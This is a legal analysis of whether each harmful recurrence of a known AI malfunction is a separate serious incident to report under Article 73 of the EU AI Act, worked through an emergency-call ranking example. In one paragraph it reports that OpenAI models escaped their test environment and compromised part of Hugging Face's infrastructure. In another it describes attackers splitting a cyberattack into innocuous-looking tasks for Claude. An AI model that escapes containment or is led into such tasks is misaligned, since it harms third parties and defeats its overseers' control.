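# Whether each recurrence of a known malfunction is a separate serious incident under the EU AI Act

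## The duty to report serious incidents and the question it leaves open

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties fall on the companies and public bodies that develop or use AI systems in fields the Act treats as high-risk, such as employment, policing and access to essential services. Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system that has reached the market must report any "serious incident" to a national authority within a fixed number of days. Article 73 has no rule for a malfunction that does harm again after the provider has reported it and found its cause. Whether the provider then owes a second report, with a second deadline, is an open question of law.

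Suppose a provider sells a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, first placed on the EU market after 2 December 2027. The system ranks stroke calls too low when the caller speaks one dialect. Patient A waits too long for an ambulance and suffers serious harm, and the provider reports the case. The provider investigates and finds the cause. Later, patient B suffers serious harm in the same way, and patient C dies. Assume the system is not a medical device and no other EU law with an equivalent reporting duty applies.

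The cases of B and C are recurrences, meaning later harms from a malfunction that has already caused harm. Their cause was also known, because the provider had identified it by the time they happened. The provider might have to file three reports, one for each patient (the separate-incident reading), or only one, with B and C as updates to the report on A (the single-incident reading). If it had declared in its documentation that the system does worse on that dialect, it might argue that it does not have to file any, because the system performed no worse than declared (the documented-failure reading).

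### Who reports, and what counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, a provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting, as the emergency call centre does in the example. The market surveillance authority is the national body that supervises products on the market and receives the reports. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to these definitions or to that of a serious incident.

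Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes two ways a system can become high-risk. Article 6(1) covers products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices, and their safety components. Article 6(2) covers the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, including access to essential public and private services. Emergency-call ranking falls under point 5(d) of Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities in dispatch.

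Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it causes one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly. Point (a) covers deaths and serious harm to someone's health. Point (b) covers disruption of critical infrastructure, which must be both serious and irreversible. Point (c) covers infringements of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and point (d) covers serious harm to property or the environment.

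The Act has no separate definition of "incident" or "malfunctioning". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. It describes a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a system that falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. It advises against drawing a strict line between the two terms. Its examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, so the treatment of the dialect seems to qualify fairly easily, at least where the provider had declared nothing about it.

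The malfunction must also cause the harm, or probably cause it. The Commission's test is whether the harm in its concrete form would have occurred without the malfunction, and indirect causes count. In one of its examples, which is close to the emergency-call case, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would have been easy to find. Patient A had a stroke before any software handled the call, so the harm that counts is the further damage that a prompt ambulance would have prevented. The Commission lists lasting impairment of a body function as a serious harm to health. It would exclude harm that stems from the users' own wrong or unexpected use, so the case would be different if a dispatcher had overridden a correct ranking.

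Recurrence is a problem because this definition covers both incidents and malfunctionings. An incident happens on a date, whereas a malfunctioning can last for months. In the example, one malfunctioning, the low ranking of one dialect, harmed three people on three dates. Article 3(49) does not settle whether this counts as one serious incident or three.

### Article 73, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where the incident occurred. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that does not know the exact location would use the deployer's place of business.

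Paragraph 2 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of such a link. In any event, the provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it learns of the serious incident (or, "where applicable", from when the deployer does). A provider that establishes the link on day three therefore may not wait until day fifteen. Paragraphs 3 and 4 shorten the 15-day limit for some harms.

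| Harm | Outer limit, from awareness |
|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days, or 2 if it is also a widespread infringement |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several Member States. The Commission thinks it must also qualify as a serious incident before the two-day limit applies. In cases of death, the causal trigger also comes earlier, because suspicion of a causal relationship is enough. Patient A's case has an outer limit of 15 days. If B and C are separate serious incidents, the outer limit is 15 days for B and 10 for C, though a provider that already knows the cause may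 reach the causal trigger much sooner.

Under paragraph 5, the provider may submit one report in two stages, first an incomplete version and then a complete one. No paragraph of Article 73 provides for a report that stays open to cover patients whom the malfunction harms later.

Paragraph 6 requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. The provider must also inform them before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission would look, among other things, at software updates to the components involved and at changes to log files. A company that wants to test a retrained ranker on the live system after patient A's case would therefore have to tell the authority first. But it would not need the authority's permission, so the paragraph hardly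 excuses leaving the fault in place until patient C calls.

The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation within seven days of being notified (paragraph 8). National authorities must immediately tell the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it (paragraph 11). If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights (paragraph 7).

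Under Article 26(5), a deployer such as a call centre that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The deployer takes on the provider's obligations if the provider cannot be reached.

Paragraphs 9 and 10 exclude many incidents from the reporting duty, which is why the example makes its two assumptions. Paragraph 9 covers Annex III systems whose providers are already subject to equivalent reporting obligations under other EU legislation, and paragraph 10 covers medical devices and their safety components. In both cases the provider has to report only incidents under point (c), the infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. If the emergency-call system had been a medical device, the death of patient C would not in itself have required a report under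 Article 73.

The malfunction might still have required a report as discrimination. The Commission would confine point (c) to infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of a different ethnic background. A ranker that fails the speakers of one dialect looks rather similar. Repetition would matter differently here, because a single badly ranked call is not large-scale but a few hundred might be. The recurrences would then help to make up one incident, rather than each counting as a separate one.

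### When the duty takes effect

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems without mentioning Article 73. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Its new version of Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, technical requirements and operators' obligations, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The rest of the Act kept its general application date of 2 August 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows.

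Article 73 binds providers of high-risk AI systems, so it binds no one until Article 6, the rule in Section 1 of Chapter III that makes a system high-risk, applies. This is so even though Article 73 is in Chapter IX and, on a literal reading of Article 113, has applied since 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page of Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, follows this reasoning and gives the start of the reporting obligation as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems under Article 6(1).

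The reporting duty in Article 73 is better read as applying from the later dates, though no court has confirmed this. The recital explaining the 2026 change cites the late arrival of standards and national authorities, and it would be odd to require incident reports about systems whose classification the same law had postponed. One could argue from the wording, however, that the legislature meant everything outside the postponed sections to start on time. The 2024 version of Article 113 postponed Article 6(1) together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", which is broad enough to include Article 73, whereas the 2026 version names only the three sections of Chapter III.

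Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, uses "substantially modified" for this condition, but that is a separate defined term in the Act, and the Official Journal text does not use it here. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, and it also covers later units of the same unchanged design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030. Many emergency call centres are public bodies, so an older call-ranking system could come under Article 73 that way. The system in the example reached the market after 2 December 2027, so these questions about older systems do not affect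 it.

The European Union's amending regulation also moves machinery to the part of Annex I for which Article 73 does not apply directly. The Commission must add matching requirements, including ones that reflect Article 73, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The draft guidance is out of date on this point because it still lists machinery among the products whose providers report under Article 73.

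### Which reports go to the AI Office

Some reports go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. Since the 2026 amendments, it has also been the sole supervisor of certain AI systems. A new paragraph, Article 75(1a), requires providers of the high-risk systems among these to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

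This rule covers two groups of systems. The first is systems that run on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The first group has exceptions for Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

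Emergency-call ranking is not in itself one of the exceptions. The company in the example would report patient A's case to the AI Office if it had built its ranker on its own general-purpose model, and to the national authority if it had bought the model from someone else. The deadlines and the duty to investigate are the same either way, because paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 apply with the necessary changes. The rules do not address recurrence in either case.

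The AI Office also receives reports under a separate duty in Article 55(1)(c), which applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the provision as requiring these providers to keep track of, document and report "without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 and sets no limit in days. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, not for models. The Commission fills that gap by pointing to its guidelines for model providers and to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which has its own reporting rules.

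In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office, and the incident was reportable under the Act, but future incidents may not be. There can be no comparable case for high-risk systems yet if, as argued above, Article 73 binds nobody before December 2027.

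### The draft guidance and its silence on recurrence

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline. According to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), it published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It asked in particular for feedback and examples on how Article 73 fits with other reporting regimes. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version that would apply from 2 August 2026.

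The final guidance does not seem to have been published. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported after the amendments of July 2026 that it was still outstanding, and Latvijas Banka also lists it as a draft. The Commission does not appear to have published a summary of the consultation responses either. The postponement has presumably removed the urgency. Spain's AI supervisor has meanwhile issued its own guide on serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

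These texts differ in legal weight. The AI Act and the amending regulation bind providers directly in every Member State. Recitals help with interpretation but create no duties. The guidance, even in final form, would only state how the Commission understands Article 73. A market surveillance authority would probably follow it, but a provider would not break the law merely by departing from it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the article means. The draft carries even less weight, and it still has bracketed ellipses where examples should be. The Code of Practice does not bind non-signatories, and the recitals of the 2026 regulation describe such codes as having limited legal effect.

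None of the draft's 67 numbered paragraphs contains a rule on repeated incidents. The closest passage is the first purpose the Commission gives for reporting, which is to provide an early warning system that lets authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns". A pattern takes more than one case, so this purpose is somewhat relevant to B and C, but the provider cannot tell from it whether to send the authority three reports or one report with two additions.

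Some respondents to the consultation objected that the draft deals with isolated events. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises its focus on failures of a single AI agent on a single occasion. (The paper also describes the guidelines as about to become binding, which overstates their force.) But the paper is about cascades, in which several systems interact and harm builds up over many occurrences, none of which explains it alone. The emergency-call case is simpler because each of the three badly ranked calls was enough by itself to harm a patient, but the draft has no rule for counting them.

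The legislature did not settle the question in 2026 either, and left the wording of Article 73 unchanged. In the same regulation, it did address repetition elsewhere. The AI Office's enforcement powers lapse after five years, and for "continuing or repeated infringements" that period starts only on the day the infringement ceases. That rule covers breaches of the law, and a serious incident need not involve a breach, so the rule cannot simply be applied to patients B and C.

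## The view that every harmful recurrence is a separate serious incident

On the separate-incident reading, the provider in the emergency-call example must report B and C as well as A, even though it already knew the cause. Hardly anyone seems to have argued for this expressly. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* did little to elicit the argument. Its questions on definitions mainly asked whether respondents agreed with the draft's examples, and it gave them 500 characters to explain a disagreement. The case for this reading must therefore rest on the text and purpose of the Act.

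### The argument from the text

Article 73(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to report "any serious incident". It does not limit this duty to incidents that differ from earlier ones. EU medical device law has a special arrangement for similar incidents, so the legislature could have included one in the AI Act.

However, the word "any" means only that a provider must report every serious incident. It does not determine how many there are. If A, B and C all belong to one long serious incident, a single report satisfies this requirement.

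The count depends more on the definition in Article 3(49), under which a malfunctioning is a serious incident only if it leads to a listed harm. The ranker may have misjudged the dialect from its first day in use, but the provider had nothing to report until patient A suffered serious harm months later. When patient B suffers serious harm, the whole definition is met again, because there is a malfunctioning, a listed harm and a causal connection between them. If A had never called, the provider would plainly have had to report B's case, and it would be odd if the harm to A removed that duty.

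The definition also describes the harm in the singular, as "the death of a person" or serious harm to "a person's health". The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the European Commission reproduces in a footnote to its draft guidance, is broader because it covers a "series of events" and harm to "groups of people". A provider could easily treat A, B and C as one such series. Article 3(49) contains neither phrase. But this difference is limited evidence of what the legislature wanted, because the OECD published its definition in May 2024, after the European Parliament's first reading of the Act. The Commission also wants reporting under the Act to align with the OECD framework wherever possible, so it might read the idea of a series into Article 3(49).

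The wording of Article 73(1) on where to report also slightly favours the separate-incident reading. The report goes to the authorities "of the Member States where that incident occurred", which ties each incident to a place. This suggests that the incident is the harmful event, such as an ambulance arriving late, rather than the software defect, which may be present in several countries at once. A defender of the single-incident reading could reply that the plural "Member States" shows that one incident can occur in several countries. But the plural may just be ordinary legislative drafting, or it may cover a single event that crosses a border, such as a power failure.

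The deadlines provide a better argument. Suppose the provider learns of patient A's case on 1 March and patient C dies in June. The ten-day limit for a death runs from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. If all three cases are one serious incident, the provider became aware of it on 1 March, and the ten days ran out on 11 March, about three months before C died. The limit makes sense only if C's death is a separate incident that the provider becomes aware of in June. One could instead start the ten days at the news of the death, whatever the provider knew before, but that already treats the death as a separate event for the deadline, and Article 73 attaches its deadlines to serious incidents, not to updates.

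Paragraph 11 also supports this view, because an authority that regards patient B's case as a repeat and takes no action would still have to notify the Commission of it.

### What an authority would miss

Purpose matters as well as wording. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the ordinary meaning of the text, its context and its purpose as the common methods of interpretation. It also considers two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (that a provision should have practical effect).

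Early warning is only the first of four purposes that paragraph 2 of the draft guidance gives for the reporting duty. The European Commission also wants the duty to make providers accountable for the safety of their products, help authorities take corrective measures in time, and increase public trust in AI by making oversight visible. Law firms have accepted this account with little argument. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the duty as the core of the EU's post-market surveillance system for AI.

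Suppose patients A and B live in Austria, and patient C lives across the border in Bavaria, where another call centre uses the same system and people speak a related dialect. The provider reports A's injury to the Austrian authority, names the dialect as the cause and says it will retrain the ranker. If the Austrian authority hears nothing more, it will have only one injured patient and a promised repair on file, and might reasonably close the case.

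From a report on B, the authority would learn that the problem is not rare, and that the repair had failed or the provider had never installed it. The reporting template, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a field for the software version, so the authority could check whether the system misranked B's call before or after the retraining. The provider is also asked whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. Answering yes takes more explanation after a second patient has suffered harm in the same way than it does after one case.

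C's death would be the first fatal harm, and the German authority would have had no report from the provider, because A's report went to Austria. The Commission would know about A from the Austrian authority and could in principle warn other countries, but the draft does not yet explain how. Its paragraph on the Commission's role contains only a note about informing other market authorities and an "Alert System".

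This reasoning assumes that the provider would otherwise not tell the authorities about B and C. It might instead include them in updates to its report on A, which could give the authorities the same facts. But if B and C are not serious incidents of their own, Article 73 does not seem to require the provider to mention them, or set a deadline for doing so.

The accountability purpose supports separate reports for another reason. By the time B calls, the provider knows what is wrong with its system, so it is more responsible for B's injury than for A's, which it may not have been able to foresee. If the first report covered every later harm, the provider would have a lighter reporting duty after finding the fault than before, and would keep that lighter duty until it fixed the fault. If each harm requires its own report, the provider has to record what it has done since the last one.

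### Recurrences that harm nobody

Even on this reading, a provider does not have to report every recurrence of the defect. Suppose the system ranks another stroke call too low, but the dispatcher notices the caller's slurred speech and sends an ambulance at once. The patient recovers as well as anyone could have hoped. The error caused none of the listed harms, so there is no serious incident to report under Article 73. That holds even if this is the fiftieth such call and the provider has known about the defect for a year.

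The European Commission notes in its draft that the Act does not require anyone to report incidents that are not serious. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that is only potentially harmful, but Article 73 has no equivalent.

The threshold is not especially high in emergency care, though. The Commission's examples of serious harm to health include a temporary impairment of a body function and a longer stay in hospital. If a late ambulance causes a stroke patient to spend an extra week in hospital, that could qualify.

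The limit weakens the early-warning argument somewhat. An authority that receives three reports knows that three people suffered serious harm, but not whether the system failed three times or three thousand. A defect that dispatchers usually catch could persist for a long time with few or no reports.

Counting harmful events one at a time also works badly when no single event causes the harm. Fernández Ashman and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack in which a state-linked group split its work into tasks that looked innocuous and had Anthropic's model Claude carry them out without the full context. They think such an attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because the harm came from the tasks together. The separate-incident reading would not help, since it requires each occurrence to lead to a listed harm by itself.

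### What counts as one incident when many people suffer harm at once

The reading is easy to apply to three patients in three different months, but harder when one defect does a great deal of harm in a short time. Suppose a faulty update makes the system rank 3,000 calls too low in one day. Most callers still get help in time, but 39 calls end in serious harm. One of those calls comes from a house where two people have carbon monoxide poisoning, so 40 people suffer serious harm. The provider might have had 3,000 serious incidents if each misranked call counts, 40 if each person harmed counts, 39 if each call that ended in serious harm counts, or one if the faulty update counts as a single incident.

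The 3,000 calls cannot all be serious incidents, because 2,961 of them did not lead to a listed harm. The phrase "a person's health" gives some support for counting each of the 40 people as a separate incident. But that would make one late ambulance two incidents because two people were waiting for it, and few people would use the word that way. An incident is normally an event, so counting the 39 calls fits better, since each happened at a particular time and place and led to harm by itself.

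The remaining possibility is to count the whole day as one episode, and the European Commission's template offers some support for this. The form has fields for a start date, an end date, the "estimated number of users affected" and one reference number, which the authority assigns "for this incident". It was evidently designed on the assumption that a single incident could last for some time and affect many people.

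AFME, a trade association for banks and other financial firms, has also described repeated errors as one incident. Its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes two cases for the final guidance. In one, faulty data about clients from a particular area causes a credit-scoring system to assess those clients wrongly again and again, which AFME calls "the incident". In the other, an update to an underlying AI model makes a recruitment system repeatedly reject candidates from one group, and AFME again treats the result as one incident.

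These examples do not carry over easily to the emergency-call case. Both concern fundamental rights, and under the Commission's large-scale test, unfair decisions usually have to be added together before there is anything to report. For deaths and injuries, one victim is enough. AFME complained that the draft refers to large-scale infringements in one place and seems to include single incidents elsewhere, and it asked for objective criteria. It also did not discuss further harm from a fault the provider has already reported.

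Counting by episode would cause a more basic problem for the separate-incident reading, because it is unclear when an episode ends. With the faulty update, a fairly natural end point is when the provider restores the old version. But the dialect fault made the system rank those callers too low every day from launch until the repair, and A, B and C were the callers who happened to suffer serious harm. If an episode lasts as long as the fault does, their three cases are one episode, and the separate-incident reading becomes the single-incident reading.

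A defender of separate incidents should therefore count harmful events, and accept that the faulty update caused 39 serious incidents in one day. This count is easier to accept if the provider could bundle similar incidents into one report. According to act legal, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a rule of this kind, under which providers may group "multiple similar incidents". The phrase implies that the incidents remain separate even when they share a report.

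Article 73 neither provides for reporting several incidents together nor prohibits it. The template has no field for related or earlier incidents, so the provider would have to list the other 38 in the free-text description. Still, an authority would probably prefer one document with 39 entries to 39 nearly identical forms, provided it arrived within the shortest deadline that applied to any of the cases.

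Bundling reduces the number of reports much less when the harms are months apart. The provider could not have included B in A's report, because B had not yet called. B and C would each need a separate report unless their reporting periods overlapped.

### Whether repeat reports contain anything new

One objection is that the authority already knows about the dialect. A third report on a known cause makes some work for the provider and takes up time that an official could spend reading about a new fault. BSA (2025), a software industry association, raised a more general version of this concern when it asked the Commission to ensure proportionality in what qualifies as a serious incident.

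Part of the answer is that B's and C's cases do contain new facts, as the Austrian and German authorities would find. Another part is that the provider may be wrong to conclude that a new case has the same cause as an earlier one. Its engineers might blame the dialect for C's death when the real cause was a poor telephone line, a fault that could affect callers everywhere. If the provider may leave out C's case because it thinks the cause is known, nobody outside the company will check, whereas a required report would let the authority compare the case with A's and ask questions.

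Reporting a recurrence also takes little work when the cause really is the same. The provider could reuse much of the previous report and would mainly have to change the date, the place, the harm and the account of what it had done since. Filing is not an admission of fault either. The European Commission's template states that a report does not represent a conclusion that the system failed or caused the alleged incident.

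The objection is more convincing from the authority's side. Each notification gives the authority another seven-day deadline for taking measures. After patient B this is useful, because the authority has to reconsider whether retraining was enough. By the fortieth notification about the same fault, it has probably ordered whatever it is going to order, and another deadline achieves little. The Commission does not want authorities to receive a flow of reports that require no action, and anyone who prefers to count the whole malfunction as one incident can cite this in support.

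## The view that one continuing malfunction is one incident

On the single-incident reading, the provider in the emergency-call example reports the low ranking of the dialect once, after patient A, and later updates that report with the cases of B and C. No one appears to have defended this position explicitly for deaths and injuries. Its best support is the definition of a serious incident and the Commission's approach to fundamental rights, where counting separate events makes little sense.

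### The malfunctioning as the incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning that leads to a harm, not as the harm itself. The provider therefore reports the cause, and one cause can lead to several harms. If a leaking gas pipe kills tenants in March, May and June, most people would say that one leak killed three people. A ranker that has misjudged a dialect since its first day in use resembles the leak, because it has one continuing fault that can harm people at different times.

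The word "malfunctioning" presumably also covers something that "incident" does not. The European Commission notes in its draft that the phrase "an incident or malfunctioning" implies that a malfunction is not an incident, whereas EU medical device law includes malfunctions in its definition of an incident. A defender of this view can argue that if every harmful event is already an incident, the legislature must have added "malfunctioning" to cover faults that outlast the event. Two of the Commission's examples fit this argument, since temporary downtime lasts for a period and a significant drop in accuracy shows only across multiple outputs.

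The Commission advises against drawing a strict line between the two terms, which weakens this argument. In a footnote on other EU laws, it also suggests that "incident" describes the concrete result of an event. In that sense, each late ambulance would be an incident.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines a serious AI incident in a way that better supports the single-incident reading. Its definition covers a "circumstance", as well as a "series of events", that leads to one of the harms it lists. Those harms are close to the ones in Article 3(49), though the OECD adds harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. A circumstance need not have a date. The low ranking of the dialect could be the circumstance, and the harms to A, B and C could be the series of events.

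The Commission wants to align with the OECD and has already reached the same result on one point. The OECD definition requires a "serious" violation of human rights. Article 3(49)(c) does not contain that word, but the Commission limits it to serious cases, reasoning that Article 73 covers only serious incidents. This is a precedent for also reading the OECD's "series of events" into Article 3(49). However, the Commission mentions only "an event" when it summarises the OECD definition in the draft's main text, and leaves the series to a footnote. The OECD definition is also not EU law, and the Commission cannot change a regulation by aligning its guidance with that definition.

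Article 73(5) gives this view some procedural support, because it lets a provider submit an incomplete initial report and complete it later. The Commission applies this to consequences as well as causes. If a provider cannot tell within two days whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible, it should submit an initial report. The known harm can therefore grow after the first report without creating a second incident. If B suffers harm while the report on A is still incomplete, the provider could reasonably describe both cases in the complete report. But Article 73(5) gives little support for treating C's death in June as part of the same incident if the provider completed its report in April.

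### Many rejections, one infringement

The reading is strongest for point (c) of the definition, the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, because of the large-scale test in paragraphs 24 to 26 of the Commission's draft.

Suppose a recruitment system marks down women who apply for engineering jobs, and 30 employers each reject 20 women because of it. One rejection is not large-scale, so it is not a serious incident on the Commission's test, but the 600 rejections together probably are one. In this example, there is no serious incident without repetition, whereas the dispute about A, B and C is over whether repetition results in more than one incident.

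The count plausibly stays at one after the provider files its report. If an employer rejects a 601st woman a week later, that rejection is no more large-scale than the first one was. A second incident would require another large group of rejections, and there is no obvious line between the two groups if the system has done the same thing throughout. It is simpler to say that one infringement has continued and grown.

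This argument depends on the large-scale threshold, which exists only in the draft. Article 3(49)(c) refers to "the infringement of obligations", and a single unlawful rejection can infringe an obligation. One of the Commission's examples of indirect causation does not fit the threshold either. In it, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags one person as unreliable, and that person does not get a loan. If the Court of Justice rejected the threshold, someone who treats each recurrence as a separate incident could count 600 incidents.

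It is also unclear, as AFME pointed out, whether the test's large-scale threshold applies to deployers. If it does, an employer that has rejected 20 women may not have a serious incident to identify, and would then have no duty under Article 26(5) to tell the provider. The provider could add up the 600 rejections only if it found out about them some other way. AFME wanted objective criteria and mentioned, as a model, the Commission's figure for property damage, which should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A number would make the threshold clearer but would not get the information to the provider.

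The Act's definition of a widespread infringement, in Article 3(61), also combines many events into one. It covers an act or omission contrary to EU law protecting the interest of individuals, and it has two limbs. Under the first, the act harms or is likely to harm the collective interests of people in at least two Member States other than the one where it took place, or where the provider or responsible deployer is established. Under the second, the act harms or is likely to harm collective interests, has common features, such as the same unlawful practice, and is occurring concurrently in at least three Member States through the same operator. (The text has neither "and" nor "or" between the limbs.)

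If the 30 employers are in Austria, Germany and Italy, the rejections could form one widespread infringement under the second limb. This assumes that equal treatment in hiring is a collective interest, meaning one that a group of people shares. The Commission's examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. More rejections in more countries would still be part of one infringement, but they could shorten the outer limit for reporting it from 15 days to two.

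Those who count each recurrence as a separate incident can cite the same definition in reply. The legislature set criteria of similarity, timing and place for treating several infringements as one, so it evidently knew how to combine similar events, but it wrote nothing comparable for deaths and injuries.

The emergency-call system could therefore cause one incident under point (c) and three under point (a). The badly ranked calls satisfy point (c) only when taken together, while the harm to each of A, B and C alone satisfies point (a). Article 3(49) does not require incidents to be counted the same way for every kind of harm, and this mixed answer fits the text better than applying the single-incident reading throughout.

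### The filtering argument

The Commission gives a practical reason for its narrow approach to fundamental rights in paragraph 25. It describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter, without which authorities could receive a flow of information on incidents that do not require "any action or awareness" from them. A defender of the single-incident reading can argue that if an authority already knows the cause of a fault and has ordered a repair, another notification about it may be the kind of information the filter should keep out.

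Industry bodies made related complaints in the consultation. BSA (2025) said that requiring companies to send a report every time a model "hiccups" would make the system noisy, costly and less able to identify serious incidents. But BSA was objecting to reports of routine glitches and low-risk events. It wanted reporting to focus on harms that materially affect people's health or safety, which include the injury to B and the death of C.

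AFME was concerned about duplicate reporting. It argued that reporting duties in financial regulation, data protection and cybersecurity law already cover practically every incident a financial firm could have, and it proposed a "report once" principle. It also suggested that a provider's report should make a deployer's report unnecessary, and that any future EU reporting hub should absorb reports under the AI Act. These proposals address one event that several laws or several companies have to report, not several events that one provider has to report under one law. AFME and BSA might well welcome the single-incident reading, but neither asked for it in these statements.

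Paragraph 25 is also an awkward basis for the single-incident reading, because it filters by whether an authority needs to know or act, while the reading filters by cause. The two can give different results, most clearly when a repair fails. B's case then has a known cause, but the authority needs to hear about it because the measure it was relying on has not worked. Paragraph 25's filter would justify leaving out some repeats, such as those that occur during an agreed recall, but not every repeat with a known cause.

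### Deciding whether two failures share a cause

A provider that wants to add B's case to A's incident must show that both came from the same malfunctioning. Neither the Act nor the draft gives a test for this, and the answer can depend on how specifically one describes the cause.

Suppose the emergency-call system first turns speech into text and then ranks the text. In A's call, the first component mistranscribed the dialect word for "numb". In C's call, it transcribed every word correctly, but the second component gave too little weight to a regional expression for dizziness. An engineer could describe this as one fault, because the training data contained too few dialect speakers, or as two faults, one in each component. The first description makes A and C one incident. But repairing the first component would not have helped C, which is a good reason for the authority to treat the cases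 separately.

It is harder still when a model gets a type of call wrong only some of the time. Suppose the system gives too low a rank to 2% of stroke calls in standard speech and 12% of those in dialect. If the dialect only adds errors, it accounts for about ten in every twelve misranked dialect calls, and the other two would have been misranked anyway. The provider may be unable to tell which two. This uncertainty undermines the claim that C's case is a repeat of A's, but the provider must still report C's death, because for a death the suspicion of a causal link is enough.

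Updates also make it hard to tell whether a malfunction has continued. Retraining changes the model's parameters, so if the retrained ranker still misjudges the dialect, one could say either that the old fault survived or that the new version has a similar one. The same issue arises for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a long-running incident may involve several versions of a system, and that new versions and safeguards may bring new sources of failure.

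The database also has many separate entries for accidents involving the same models of car. Some clearly had different causes, such as sudden braking on a highway and a misidentified stop sign. But the reports often lack the technical details to distinguish the accidents, and investigators group them together. A provider has better information than a newspaper reader, though Paeth and colleagues warn that a developer's logs may also be inadequate.

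A workable test would probably have to make the provider prove that a malfunction is a repeat. It could require the provider to show that the same component failed, in the same software version, on the same type of input, and otherwise to treat the case as new. Many real repeats would then be reported as new incidents, but an unnecessary report does less harm than an authority's failure to notice a second fault.

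### Variants in the AI Incident Database

The database's editors proposed their own test in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), which defines a "variant" as an incident that has the same causative factors as a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same systems. Their example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If every misidentification of a Palestinian became known, the editors would have to decide whether each one was a new incident, and processing them all by hand would soon overwhelm them. Under the proposal, they would file the later cases as variants of the first.

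The volume of cases was the main reason for the change. In a post introducing variants, the AI Incident Database showed its total rising from somewhat under 100 incidents in November 2020 to just over 400 in December 2022. The editors expected the curve to "soon become vertical" as companies released generative models, which can repeat the same kind of error thousands of times.

If B's case happened before the retraining, it would be a fairly clear variant of A's. C's case is doubtful on two of the three criteria, because the retrained ranker may not be the same system and a death may not be a harm similar to a lasting impairment.

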